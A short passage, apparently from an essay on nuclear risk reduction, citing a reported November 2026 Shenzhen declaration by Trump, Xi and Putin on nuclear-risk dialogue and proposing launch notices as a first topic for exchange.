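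Any of these exchanges requires governments willing to talk. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Launch notices would be a sensible first subject, since the United States and Russia already exchange them and China could join without revealing anything about its software.
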